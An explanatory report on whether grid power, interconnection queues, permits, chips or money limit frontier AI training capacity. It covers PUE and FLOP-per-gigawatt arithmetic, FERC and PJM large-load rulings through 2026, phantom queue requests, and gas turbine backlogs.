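# Power, permits and sites as limits on frontier AI training capacity

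## What a frontier training site needs and when a constraint binds

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its time and uses the largest amounts of computation. The machines for such a run now fill campuses that draw as much electricity as a city, so engineers measure their demand in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Developers often say that electricity holds them back. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told a podcast that his company would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow AI progress by 2030. Others think that chips, money or permission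 to build matters more, or that no shortage will last long.

### From the chip to the grid

During training, a model learns patterns from data through small calculations called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference is the later stage, when the finished model answers users' requests. These requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread inference over many places. Developers also spend heavily on experiments, including models they never release.

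Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power, so a company's total capacity is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to company disclosures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its computing that year went to inference, and experiments took much of the rest.

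Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the largest seller. One of its standard products, the GB200 NVL72, is a fridge-sized rack that holds 72 GPUs and draws a nominal 132 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 110 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates in the rack and passes the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

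Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database describes how researchers identify AI sites in satellite images by their supporting equipment, which is easier to see from above than the computers. They look for the fans of the cooling units, the rows of backup diesel generators and the substation, where power from the grid enters the site. Connecting the substation to the grid requires interconnection, the process of studying, approving and building the link. A site of this size counts as a large load, a customer big enough to need its own grid study. Some developers install on-site generation, usually gas turbines, so they can start operating before the link is ready, though almost all such sites are expected to join the grid eventually.

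Optical fiber connects the racks and buildings. The developer also needs land and local permits, typically for construction, water and air quality. Even a site that takes all its power from the grid normally needs the air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. With these needs met, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

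### Which gigawatt

An announcement of "a 1 GW site" can refer to IT power or total facility power. IT power is what the servers and their networking equipment draw. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 for other operators. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of a site's power.

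The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because some machines are idle or down for maintenance. But a utility has to plan for peak demand, so facility power is the figure that matters for a grid connection.

### What a gigawatt buys

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis covers a 10 GW cluster. Dividing that cluster's yield by ten gives the yield of a site with 1 GW of facility power.

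| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 132 kW, plus 10% for other IT equipment, times a PUE of 1.35 | about 196 kW |
| Racks | 1 GW divided by 196 kW | about 5,100 |
| GPUs | 72 per rack | about 370,000 |
| Peak speed | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second per rack, in 8-bit arithmetic | nearly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| One training run | 30% utilization for 100 days | about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

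That is about ten times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI then ranked as the largest training run to date. Utilization, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI has seen values from 17% to 55% in past runs, which would put the result between about 2.7 and 8.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (widely used in 2023 and 2024) that would match a site's peak speed. The table implies about 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, work out to about 1,240. This agreement is only modest evidence that the estimate is right, since both numbers rely on the same Nvidia data sheets. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, comes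 out at about 790. The same electricity can therefore provide about a third less computation, depending on whose chips a developer can get.

### When a constraint binds

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total capacity, so that only more of it would raise capacity now. A simple model makes this precise:

*usable capacity at a given date = the smallest of (delivered chips, powered buildings, permitted sites, available money)*

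Chips, powered buildings, permits and money can be compared only in the same unit, here gigawatts. Chips convert at 196 kW per rack, as above. Money converts at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power in Epoch AI's cost model, with around two thirds going to servers and networks. If a company has chips for 1.2 GW, powered buildings for 0.8 GW, permits for 2 GW and $45 billion, enough for 1.5 GW, it can run 0.8 GW because powered buildings are the tightest limit. Another 100,000 GPUs would not raise that total. Another 0.5 GW of powered buildings would raise it only to 1.2 GW, because the company would then run out of chips.

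Which constraint binds depends on the date. Every lawfully powered building already stands on a permitted site, so permits can rarely be the smallest term for capacity today. They bind for a later date by limiting what a developer can have built and powered by then. The way to use the model is to ask, for each input, how much could be ready by, say, 2028 if the other three were plentiful. The terms also affect one another. A company with enough money can buy turbines instead of waiting for the grid, so a shortage of grid power may raise its costs without reducing its capacity.

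Idle stock and price premiums show which input binds. Chips waiting in warehouses suggest a shortage of buildings or power, while empty halls that already have power suggest a shortage of chips. If developers will pay far above the usual price for a site that already has power, they are short of power.

A large stock of uninstalled chips may reflect a shortage of powered buildings, but an ordinary installation delay also produces one when sales grow as fast as they have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave gave its own delay as about three months in May 2025 and as a matter of weeks later that year.

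The hourly rental price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center in Memphis and part of another, possibly at a large premium. These prices show that working capacity was scarce, but not whether the shortage was in chips, buildings or power, because renters pay for all three together. Identifying the source would require comparing prices for powered halls without chips with prices for chips alone.

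The binding constraint may differ by company. Zuckerberg's remark describes a company with money and chips that lacked power. Newer companies face a different problem, because utilities worry that a young firm might default on a long power contract. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build for them. That obstacle may be fading, at least for Anthropic, since Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study that financing was unlikely to be the immediate blocker to frontier growth.

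In China, chips appear to be the scarce input. US export controls restrict access to the most advanced chips, and Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site.

The binding constraint can also change from year to year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A leading developer can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the available chips. Once its share is large, total chip production also limits its growth.

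### How fast demand is growing

The standard projection for a single run comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI. It put the largest runs of 2025 at 100–150 megawatts and projects 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The method rests on one formula:

*growth in power = growth in training computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)*

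More efficient chips do the same work with less power, and a longer run lets a smaller cluster finish the same job. Computation has grown by roughly 4× a year, run length by 1.26× and efficiency by 1.4×. These rates imply that power grows by about 2.3× a year, close to the historical 2.2×.

For its projections to 2030, EPRI kept growth in computation at 4.2× a year and changed the other two terms. The efficiency of a broad set of GPUs had improved by 26% a year and that of a small set of popular AI chips by 40%, so the low case assumes a rate midway between them, 33%. The high case, 52%, adds a one-time doubling from training in 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers then in use but take less energy to process. Epoch AI now believes most frontier runs already use 8-bit numbers. If so, developers have already made much of that gain, and efficiency should improve more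 slowly from here unless precision falls again.

Training runs had been getting longer by 26% a year across notable models and by about 50% a year among the largest. EPRI assumed growth of only 10–20% a year from 2025 on. Many runs already last around 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months would lose to one that started later on better hardware and finished on the same day. Competition pushes developers to keep runs well short of that length.

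These ranges give growth in power of 2.2× to 2.9× a year. Over five years, the difference between those rates compounds to a factor of four, which is the full gap between 4 GW and 16 GW. The assumption about run length is the main reason the projection exceeds the historical trend, and it is open to doubt. Developers who cannot lengthen their runs might build bigger clusters faster, as in EPRI's model, or they might accept slower growth in computation, which would keep demand near the bottom of the range. EPRI also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. The projection describes what developers would want if nothing stopped them, so it is not evidence that power will or won't be a constraint.

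Total demand has exceeded earlier estimates. EPRI assumed about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI estimated about 30 GW for the end of that year, which is comparable to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the rated power of every AI chip sold by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. Part of the gap is due to timing, since EPRI used data from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's figure also includes chips that were not yet running.

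Epoch AI's database allows a rough update. As of December 3, 2026, the facilities it lists had 20.4 GW of power and an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. Scaling up in proportion gives about 44 GW worldwide, with a range of 26 to 68 GW because the 46% is uncertain. Sites outside the database may also use more power for the same computation.

### Why place matters

Even at these levels, AI uses a small part of the world's electricity. All data centers together, including those not used for AI, consume around 1.5% of it, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but their demand is heavily concentrated in a few places. Frontier training has increased that concentration because of the assumption that a large run must take place on one campus with very fast internal links, which may be called the single-site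 requirement. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and must repeatedly combine their results, about every five seconds in the run that Epoch AI modeled. Slow links would leave expensive chips idle. Developers therefore looked for single sites that could power all the chips, and the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

A country can have plenty of spare electricity and still have no single site that can get enough of it for frontier training. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW, and the country's strongest transmission corridors carry 6–7 GW over long distances. John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". The first xAI data center in Memphis drew around 150 MW, which was already 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

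Whether a training run must stay on one campus changes how the minimum-of-inputs model applies. Suppose a developer has three campuses that can run 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 GW. If the run must stay on one campus, its limit is 0.8 GW, and the developer needs a bigger site to go further. If it can span all three, the limit is close to their sum, 1.9 GW, and a modest grid connection almost anywhere is worth having. Google has already trained Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, so a run does not always have to stay on one campus.

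## The view that grid connection sets the pace

The plainest case for this view is *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The evidence is mostly how developers behave. They choose sites by speed-to-power, the time from choosing a site to receiving the electricity it needs, and care much less about the price of power or land. CSIS considers advanced chips a less pressing constraint because the largest cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant.

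Executives have described the same shortage. Mark Zuckerberg made his remark about energy and bigger clusters on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he had chips in stock that he couldn't plug in because he lacked buildings with power. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has predicted that electricity will limit all future data centers (quoted in Gillett 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*).

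Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Huang sells chips partly on how much computation they do per watt, so he gains when customers believe they are short of power. Nadella's remark is better evidence because it describes idle chips, which a shortage of powered buildings should produce. But a building can lack power because either the grid connection or the construction is late, and his remark doesn't show which. Zuckerberg's statement is more than two years old, and the binding constraint may have changed since then.

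### Energy or connections

*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but too few connections to deliver it. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Every American grid also has more power plant capacity waiting to connect than it has peak demand. The queue therefore delays both the data centers' own connections and the plants that could supply them.

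CSIS is less sure that the power exists. American power plants have a combined rated capacity of 1,318 GW, 172 GW more than in 2010. But planners count only what a plant is likely to deliver when demand peaks. PJM Interconnection, which runs the country's largest grid, credits a nuclear plant with 95% of its rated capacity, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. Because wind and solar have replaced a lot of coal, CSIS finds that national capacity by this measure has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. A campus that draws 1 GW around the clock would need about 1.3 GW of new gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar to cover its demand at the peak, before adding any reserve.

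The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a grid can have plenty of electricity over a year and still run short on the hottest afternoon. Works in Progress reports that the Texas grid operator forecasts a supply shortfall in the summer of 2028, and that PJM failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity for its projected needs. The claim that there is no energy shortage therefore holds for most hours but looks doubtful for hours of peak demand.

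If the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year, a training campus that agrees to cut its draw in those hours could connect without waiting for a new power plant. The campus has to wait for new plants or supply its own power if the shortage lasts for long stretches.

### How a site gets connected

A developer who wants a gigawatt usually starts with a request to the local utility. The next step varies by region. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, describes the process in PJM in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A utility that already takes service from PJM notifies PJM of the new load and amends their agreement. A customer without such an agreement files a new request for transmission service, which joins the same queue as requests from power plants.

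Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid and simulate how power would flow at peak demand. Electricity spreads over all available paths, so a campus in one county can overload a line in another. The engineers list every line and transformer that would exceed its limit, work out which upgrades are needed, and estimate their cost.

The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to continue. Nearly 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage, according to Works in Progress. For projects that continue, the operator works out how to make the physical connection and quotes a second price. If the developer accepts it, the parties sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts work on the upgrades.

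A utility can easily charge a data center campus for a short line that serves only that campus, but an upgrade to the shared network also serves other customers, and utilities often recover its cost from all customers. Buckeye, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of new load in the zone around Northern Virginia, most of it from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

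That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the $30 billion that a gigawatt campus costs in Epoch AI's model. A frontier developer could pay the whole bill without changing its plans. But if the utility builds the line and the campus never opens, other customers may have to pay for the line. That risk gives regulators and utilities a reason to move carefully, even when the developer would spend more to move faster.

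Construction comes last and can take years. Works in Progress cites a survey of power plant developers in which building transmission was the top cause of delay. The utility needs large transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission network and the site, and high-voltage breakers, which cut the current when something fails. Manufacturers, many of them foreign, make this equipment to order. In 2024, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, put the wait for large transformers at 80 to 210 weeks. The upper figure is about four years, twice as long as the fastest developers have taken to build a whole campus. Those developers must have ordered early or found equipment that someone else had already ordered.

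### Why the queue is slow

Most American grid operators process connection requests in the order they arrive. Regulators chose this rule in the early 2000s, when the grid had spare capacity, to stop utilities from favoring their own plants. Now a campus with customers and money can wait behind a project that will never be built. A place in the queue costs little, so developers have an incentive to apply early and file extra requests, which lengthen the wait for everyone.

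Withdrawals make things worse because they can force engineers to redo studies. Suppose project A's study shows that it needs a new line. The engineers add that line to their model, and project B then looks fine because the model includes it. If A drops out, nobody builds the line, and the engineers may have to study B again and charge it more. Works in Progress reports an extreme case in which a restudy raised a 242-megawatt wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

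Operators have responded by studying requests in groups. If one member of a large group leaves, the results for the others change less, and the members can share the cost of a major line. But groups have fixed entry dates, and missing one can cause a long delay. The nuclear company Oklo said that a 750-megawatt power project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current cycle. FERC rejected Oklo's complaint (Howland, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*, 2026).

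The focus on peak hours also adds delay. Suppose a transmission corridor can carry 4 GW, and it carries 3.5 GW on the hottest afternoon of the year and 2.5 GW in a normal hour. A study of the hottest afternoon would show only 0.5 GW of spare capacity, so a 1 GW campus would have to wait for a new line, even though the corridor could supply it for most of the year.

Texas connects power plants before grid upgrades are complete and reduces their output when the lines are full, an approach called connect-and-manage. Works in Progress says this is a large part of why projects move through the Texas queue faster than through any other. Every organized American grid offers something similar, yet developers choose the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they request. Outside Texas, grid operators pay plants for being available at peak demand, and plants that can't guarantee their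 output at those times lose the payments.

A data center has no such payments to lose, but its chips sit idle during an interruption. Losing a few dozen hours of training time a year would matter little compared with waiting two more years to start, so frontier developers ought to find interruptible service more attractive than power plants do.

### What the waiting times measure

People who argue that the grid sets the pace often quote waiting times together that concern different things.

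| Figure | Who waits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 months in 2005, 55 months in 2023 | Power plants | Median wait for interconnection |
| 34.2 months | Projects with agreements signed in 2023 | Median time from request to agreement, before construction of the upgrades |
| Up to 7 years | Data centers in Northern Virginia | Longest wait for electricity supply |
| At least 18 months | One power project in Virginia | Extra delay from missing one study cycle, by its developer's estimate |

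None of these figures measures the wait for a typical frontier training site. The rise from under 20 to 55 months affects a data center only indirectly, when its region needs new power plants before it can serve more load. CSIS thinks this is now normal, and that each new gigawatt of demand requires a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region. If so, a campus whose own connection is ready could still have to wait for a new power plant to be connected.

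The seven-year figure is for data centers, but it is the upper end of the range in Northern Virginia, the most crowded market in the world. Companies keep building there because its fiber networks put them close to users and to other data centers, but a training run doesn't need to be close to either. CSIS notes that developers of training sites are going where they can get power sooner, and that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data centers, have attracted multi-gigawatt projects.

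For training, the relevant wait for power is the one at the quickest site that is big enough. The largest campuses have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so for some developers this wait has been short. It should get longer as single sites grow from 1 GW toward 5 GW, because fewer places can supply that much power.

### Phantom requests

The main objection to the grid view is that many of the requests aren't real. In August, the Texas queue held an estimated 474 GW of requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about five and a half times the most that Texas's main grid has ever supplied at once, which was 85.9 GW in August 2024, according to Works in Progress.

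The companies asking to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid can't all intend to build. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that many AI campuses would cost about $14 trillion, and their capacity would be more than ten times the rough estimate of 44 GW for all the AI capacity in the world. The queue has also grown implausibly fast. Data centers accounted for 143.5 GW of requests in October 2025, although the later total of 474 GW may also include other kinds of customer. The governor of Texas called for an audit of the data centers in the queue, and the grid operator delayed its first group study.

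Some developers apply for a grid connection before they have a customer, and others submit the same project in several places to see which utility answers first. Developers have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000 to connect to American grids.

Higher fees should discourage speculative requests, but the fees operators charge are small for a business of this size. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, requires a $10,000 application fee from large loads and up to $300,000 in deposits for its main studies. FERC found that the deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may stop applicants who have no funding, but a developer could file at ten sites for about $3 million, which is 0.01% of the cost of a gigawatt campus.

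So the length of a queue is a poor guide to real demand, and errors in forecasts based on it can be expensive. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new capacity for data centers. After utilities cut their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM may now buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

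The purchase covers only the gap between supply and demand, so a small change in demand can change it a lot, and a drop of more than 90% does not necessarily mean the shortage is over. The purchase fell by 6.2 GW, while PJM had expected data centers to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. If the demand forecasts fell by roughly the same amount as the purchase, about four fifths of that expected growth remains.

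The objection weakens the argument about a shortage of power plants more than the argument about delays in connecting to the grid. Phantom campuses use no electricity, so the country may need fewer new power plants than the forecasts imply. But they still take up engineers' time and cause restudies when they withdraw, so developers with real projects have to wait behind them.

Fake connection requests also make the delay easier to fix. Grid operators could remove them without building anything, and the study queue could then shrink quickly. Transformers and lines would still take years. Construction times are therefore a better basis for expecting the grid to remain a limit through 2030, since a determined regulator could shorten the paperwork much sooner.

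### The federal response

On October 23, 2025, the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads. His proposal would have standardized the procedures and had grid operators study new loads together with new power plants. A power plant next to a campus can supply it directly, so the pair may need fewer grid upgrades than either would alone. *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*, by Enchanted Rock, a company that sells on-site generators, highlights the proposal's 60-day study for sites that agree to cut their draw or run their own generation when the grid needs it.

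On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with a weaker measure, issuing six separate orders, one to each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, because it considered the regions too different for one rule. Each operator had to defend its existing tariff, the legal rulebook for its grid, or explain how it would change it. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that draws at least 50 megawatts, a twentieth of a gigawatt campus's demand, from the high-voltage network at a single site.

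The orders didn't themselves alter any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* pointed out. They told operators to address five matters:

- how customers apply and how operators study the requests
- who pays for upgrades
- sites that share a connection with a power plant
- service for loads that can cut their draw
- power plants built to serve a large load nearby

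FERC also told operators to leave existing deals alone and to give customers time to finish agreements that were nearly complete. Developers who had already secured power kept their advantage. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve a service that would let large loads connect without bringing enough new generation to cover their needs. In return, these loads would have to reduce their use before other customers in an emergency. PJM presented this as a way to admit data centers without risking blackouts for households.

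FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on October 9. It found that the rules for cutting off large loads intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Breslin (2026) reported in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* that a change in how PJM tracks very large customers will go ahead.

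The legal problem will probably come back. FERC regulates transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate retail sales and decide where power plants go. A data center is usually a retail customer that needs a lot of transmission, so it falls under both. Any rule that makes data centers bring their own power plants or accept power cuts raises the same question of jurisdiction, which limits PJM's options. Earlier in the year, FERC also denied a complaint asking it to establish PJM's authority to turn large loads away, RTO Insider reported.

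On November 16, the operators filed their answers to the June orders. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single year-long review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

SPP was already ahead of the other grid operators. In January FERC approved SPP's faster study process for power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away. In June FERC approved SPP's conditional service, which supplies a large load whenever the grid has room, for up to seven years, while the customer arranges permanent supply and the utility builds the grid upgrades.

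| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would change for a gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's national rule | FERC chose six regional orders instead | The same procedure in every region, and a 60-day study if the site agreed to cuts |
| FERC's orders of June 18 | Operators have filed answers | Nothing immediately; later, written rules for applications, studies and costs |
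| PJM's interim service | FERC rejected it on October 9 | A connection without matching new generation, with the site among the first to lose power in an emergency |
| PJM's joint one-year study | Proposed on November 16 | One study for the campus and its power plant, with a result in a year |
| SPP's conditional service | Approved on June 5 | Interruptible power for up to seven years before the upgrades are ready |
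| PJM's interim service for sites beside power plants | FERC set terms on June 18 | An earlier start on interruptible power, while the utility builds the upgrades |

The joint study would help most where paperwork causes the delay. If it cut the time from request to agreement from 34 months to about 15, including a few months for negotiation, a developer would get an agreement a year and a half sooner. The utility would still have to build the line and wait for the transformers.

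Interruptible service helps a company trying to train a model next year more than a quicker connection study does, because the site can start before the necessary grid upgrades are complete. Under PJM's old rules, a large data center with a full connection would probably have had to wait for all of those upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

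It comes with conditions that matter at this scale. SPP requires that a large load change its draw by no more than 20 megawatts per minute unless the operator directs otherwise, so a gigawatt campus would take 50 minutes to go from idle to full power. The site must also let the transmission operator disconnect it remotely. A company could accommodate these conditions by saving a training run's progress often and using batteries to smooth changes in demand, but it would have to plan for both from the start.

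The federal orders also don't cover some of the places where frontier developers build. They apply to Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which is in PJM's territory. They don't apply to the main Texas grid, which supplies OpenAI's campus in Abilene, or to the parts of the Southeast and West where utilities run their own grids, including the one that serves xAI in Memphis. Developers in those areas depend on state officials, local utilities and whatever power they can arrange themselves.

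## The view that money can buy a way round the grid

A developer that can't get a grid connection in time can burn gas on site, build a solar farm with batteries, or agree to use less grid power when supply is short. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that AI companies can easily afford these options, so power shortages will add months to construction times but not years.

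Epoch AI argues that American power supply has been flat for about four decades because demand has been flat too. If Americans had wanted more electricity than the country could produce, its price should have risen, but after inflation the price has hardly changed in twenty years. Epoch AI was replying to a popular argument that, because China's power supply has soared while America's hasn't, America can't build power plants and will lose the AI race for lack of electricity.

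That seems right about the past, but it is less informative about how fast an industry can expand after decades without growth. Another 100 GW of demand by 2030 would equal about 10% of America's peak capacity. Total demand would have to grow by 2–3% a year, a pace the country has not reached since about the 1980s.

The rest of the case is about prices. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a frontier data center cost about ten times as much as its power. A company willing to buy the chips should therefore also be willing to pay a premium for the power to run them. Even if the price of power tripled, it would cost only about 30% as much as the chips.

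### Where 100 gigawatts could come from

Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030. To be safe, it tests a higher case of 100 GW, about four times California's average power use, and considers three main sources for that power.

| Source | Starting figure | Discount | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | More than 100 GW of new US capacity by 2030 | Planners count about 80% of it at peak demand | 80 GW, shared with other customers |
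| Solar | 40 GW a year for five years, or 200 GW | Divide by five | 40 GW, shared with other customers |
| Flexible load | 76 GW if data centers cut 0.25% of their annual use, 126 GW if they cut 1% | None, though the estimate may be too optimistic | 76–126 GW |

The total is at least 196 GW, but other customers will take some of the gas and solar, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much. If AI gets half of each and half of the lower estimate for flexible load is usable, the total is 98 GW, which is just about enough. Without any flexible load it is 60 GW, which is within the 30–80 GW that Epoch AI expects but well short of 100 GW. Under these assumptions, reaching about 100 GW therefore depends on flexible load, which has the shortest track record of the three.

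Supply could also be higher than estimated, because companies could spend more on turbines and panels than they now plan to, and geothermal startups promise hundreds of megawatts by 2028. Some forecasts put demand far higher, at around 250 GW. The sources in the table could not cover that much, but Epoch AI doubts that anyone will spend the $7.5 trillion needed to build that many data centers.

The largest training runs may also need 4 GW or more by 2030, and enough power nationally doesn't mean that much is available at one site. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Oracle found several gigawatt-scale sites within about a year. That is encouraging, though a 1 GW site is much easier to find than a 4 GW one. Companies might also split a run across several sites.

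### What a month of delay costs

To estimate how much extra a developer should pay to get power sooner, consider a campus with 1 GW of facility power and about 5,100 racks. Suppose the racks are worth $15 billion, or about $3 million each, and the owner writes them off over five years.

- The racks lose $15 billion ÷ 60 = $250 million of value a month, whether or not they are running.
- A year of electricity at full power and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million.
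- Paying triple for one year adds $1.4 billion.
- $1.4 billion ÷ $250 million a month = 5.6 months.

So a year of very expensive power pays for itself if it lets the owner switch on already-purchased chips about six months sooner. If the site uses 70% of its capacity on average, the extra cost of power falls to about $1 billion and the break-even point falls to four months.

Bypassing the grid could realistically triple the price of electricity. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) estimate that small gas plants of 10–20 megawatts, with turbines derived from jet engines, produce electricity at 25 to 30 cents a kilowatt-hour. Bigger plants cost much less to run.

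The example supports the argument less strongly than Epoch AI's ratio of ten to one. The racks lose $3 billion in value a year and the electricity costs $0.7 billion, a ratio of about four to one. If the electricity cost three times as much, it would come to $2.1 billion a year, or 70% of what the racks lose.

On the other hand, a working chip is usually worth more to its owner than the value it loses. Newkirk and colleagues value an H100 at its rental price, $2.40 an hour, because an owner who can't get at least that much from a chip should rent it out. In their model, 100,000 H100s need a site of about 131 megawatts, so a 1 GW site would hold roughly 760,000. Those chips would rent for $1.3 billion a month, so about a month's rent would cover the year of triple-price electricity.

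That is probably too generous, because the rent also has to cover the electricity, the staff and the building, and putting 760,000 GPUs on the market would push the price down. The break-even point is more likely between one and six months, which is still short compared with a grid connection that takes years.

The calculation changes if the developer hasn't bought the chips yet, because it can postpone the order, keep its $15 billion for now and perhaps get a better chip later. Delay still means giving up a lead over its competitors, which may matter a great deal to a frontier company but is hard to value in dollars.

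### Gas turbines

Developers can pay to get around the grid only if there is another source of power to buy. So far, most have bought gas. OpenAI's campus in Abilene and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana both rely on it.

Epoch AI bases its optimism about gas on the plans of the three largest turbine manufacturers, which have about 85% of the market. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens made 17 GW in 2024 and plans 22 GW a year until 2027, then more than 30 GW. Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its output within two years. GE Vernova and Siemens alone should make more than 200 GW by 2030.

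But that supply is for the whole world. American customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If each company's turbines are split between countries in the same proportions as its revenue, American customers of all kinds would get around 70 GW from the two companies between 2026 and 2030, which planners would count as less than 60 GW at peak demand. Mitsubishi and smaller makers would add to that.

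Newkirk and colleagues report waiting lists of four to seven years for new turbines. Waits that long are possible even with these production plans, because the plans cover how many turbines leave the factory each year, while the wait also depends on how many customers have already ordered.

In October 2025 GE Vernova (2025) reported that its orders and reservations for gas equipment had risen from 55 to 62 GW in three months. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected them to approach 70 GW by December, according to Utility Dive. They reached 83 GW, according to the company's next results. Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) that they stood at 116 GW by the end of June 2026 and that the company was taking reservations for 2031.

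The 116 GW backlog is about five years of production at 20 to 24 GW a year. It grew by 61 GW in the year to June 2026. If the factories shipped around 20 GW in that time, customers signed up for about four times as much as the company could make.

GE Vernova's backlog ran into 2028 when Epoch AI published its essay, and into 2031 seven months later. The company has hired hundreds of workers and installed new machines to expand production, but other customers have already claimed most of what it will make this decade.

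A developer can still try to buy someone else's place in line for a turbine. Epoch AI expects this to happen, since AI companies can outbid almost anyone. This is a good plan for a single company, but it works less well for the industry as a whole, because utilities ordered some of the turbines to serve data centers. If an AI company buys one of those, the total power available for AI stays the same.

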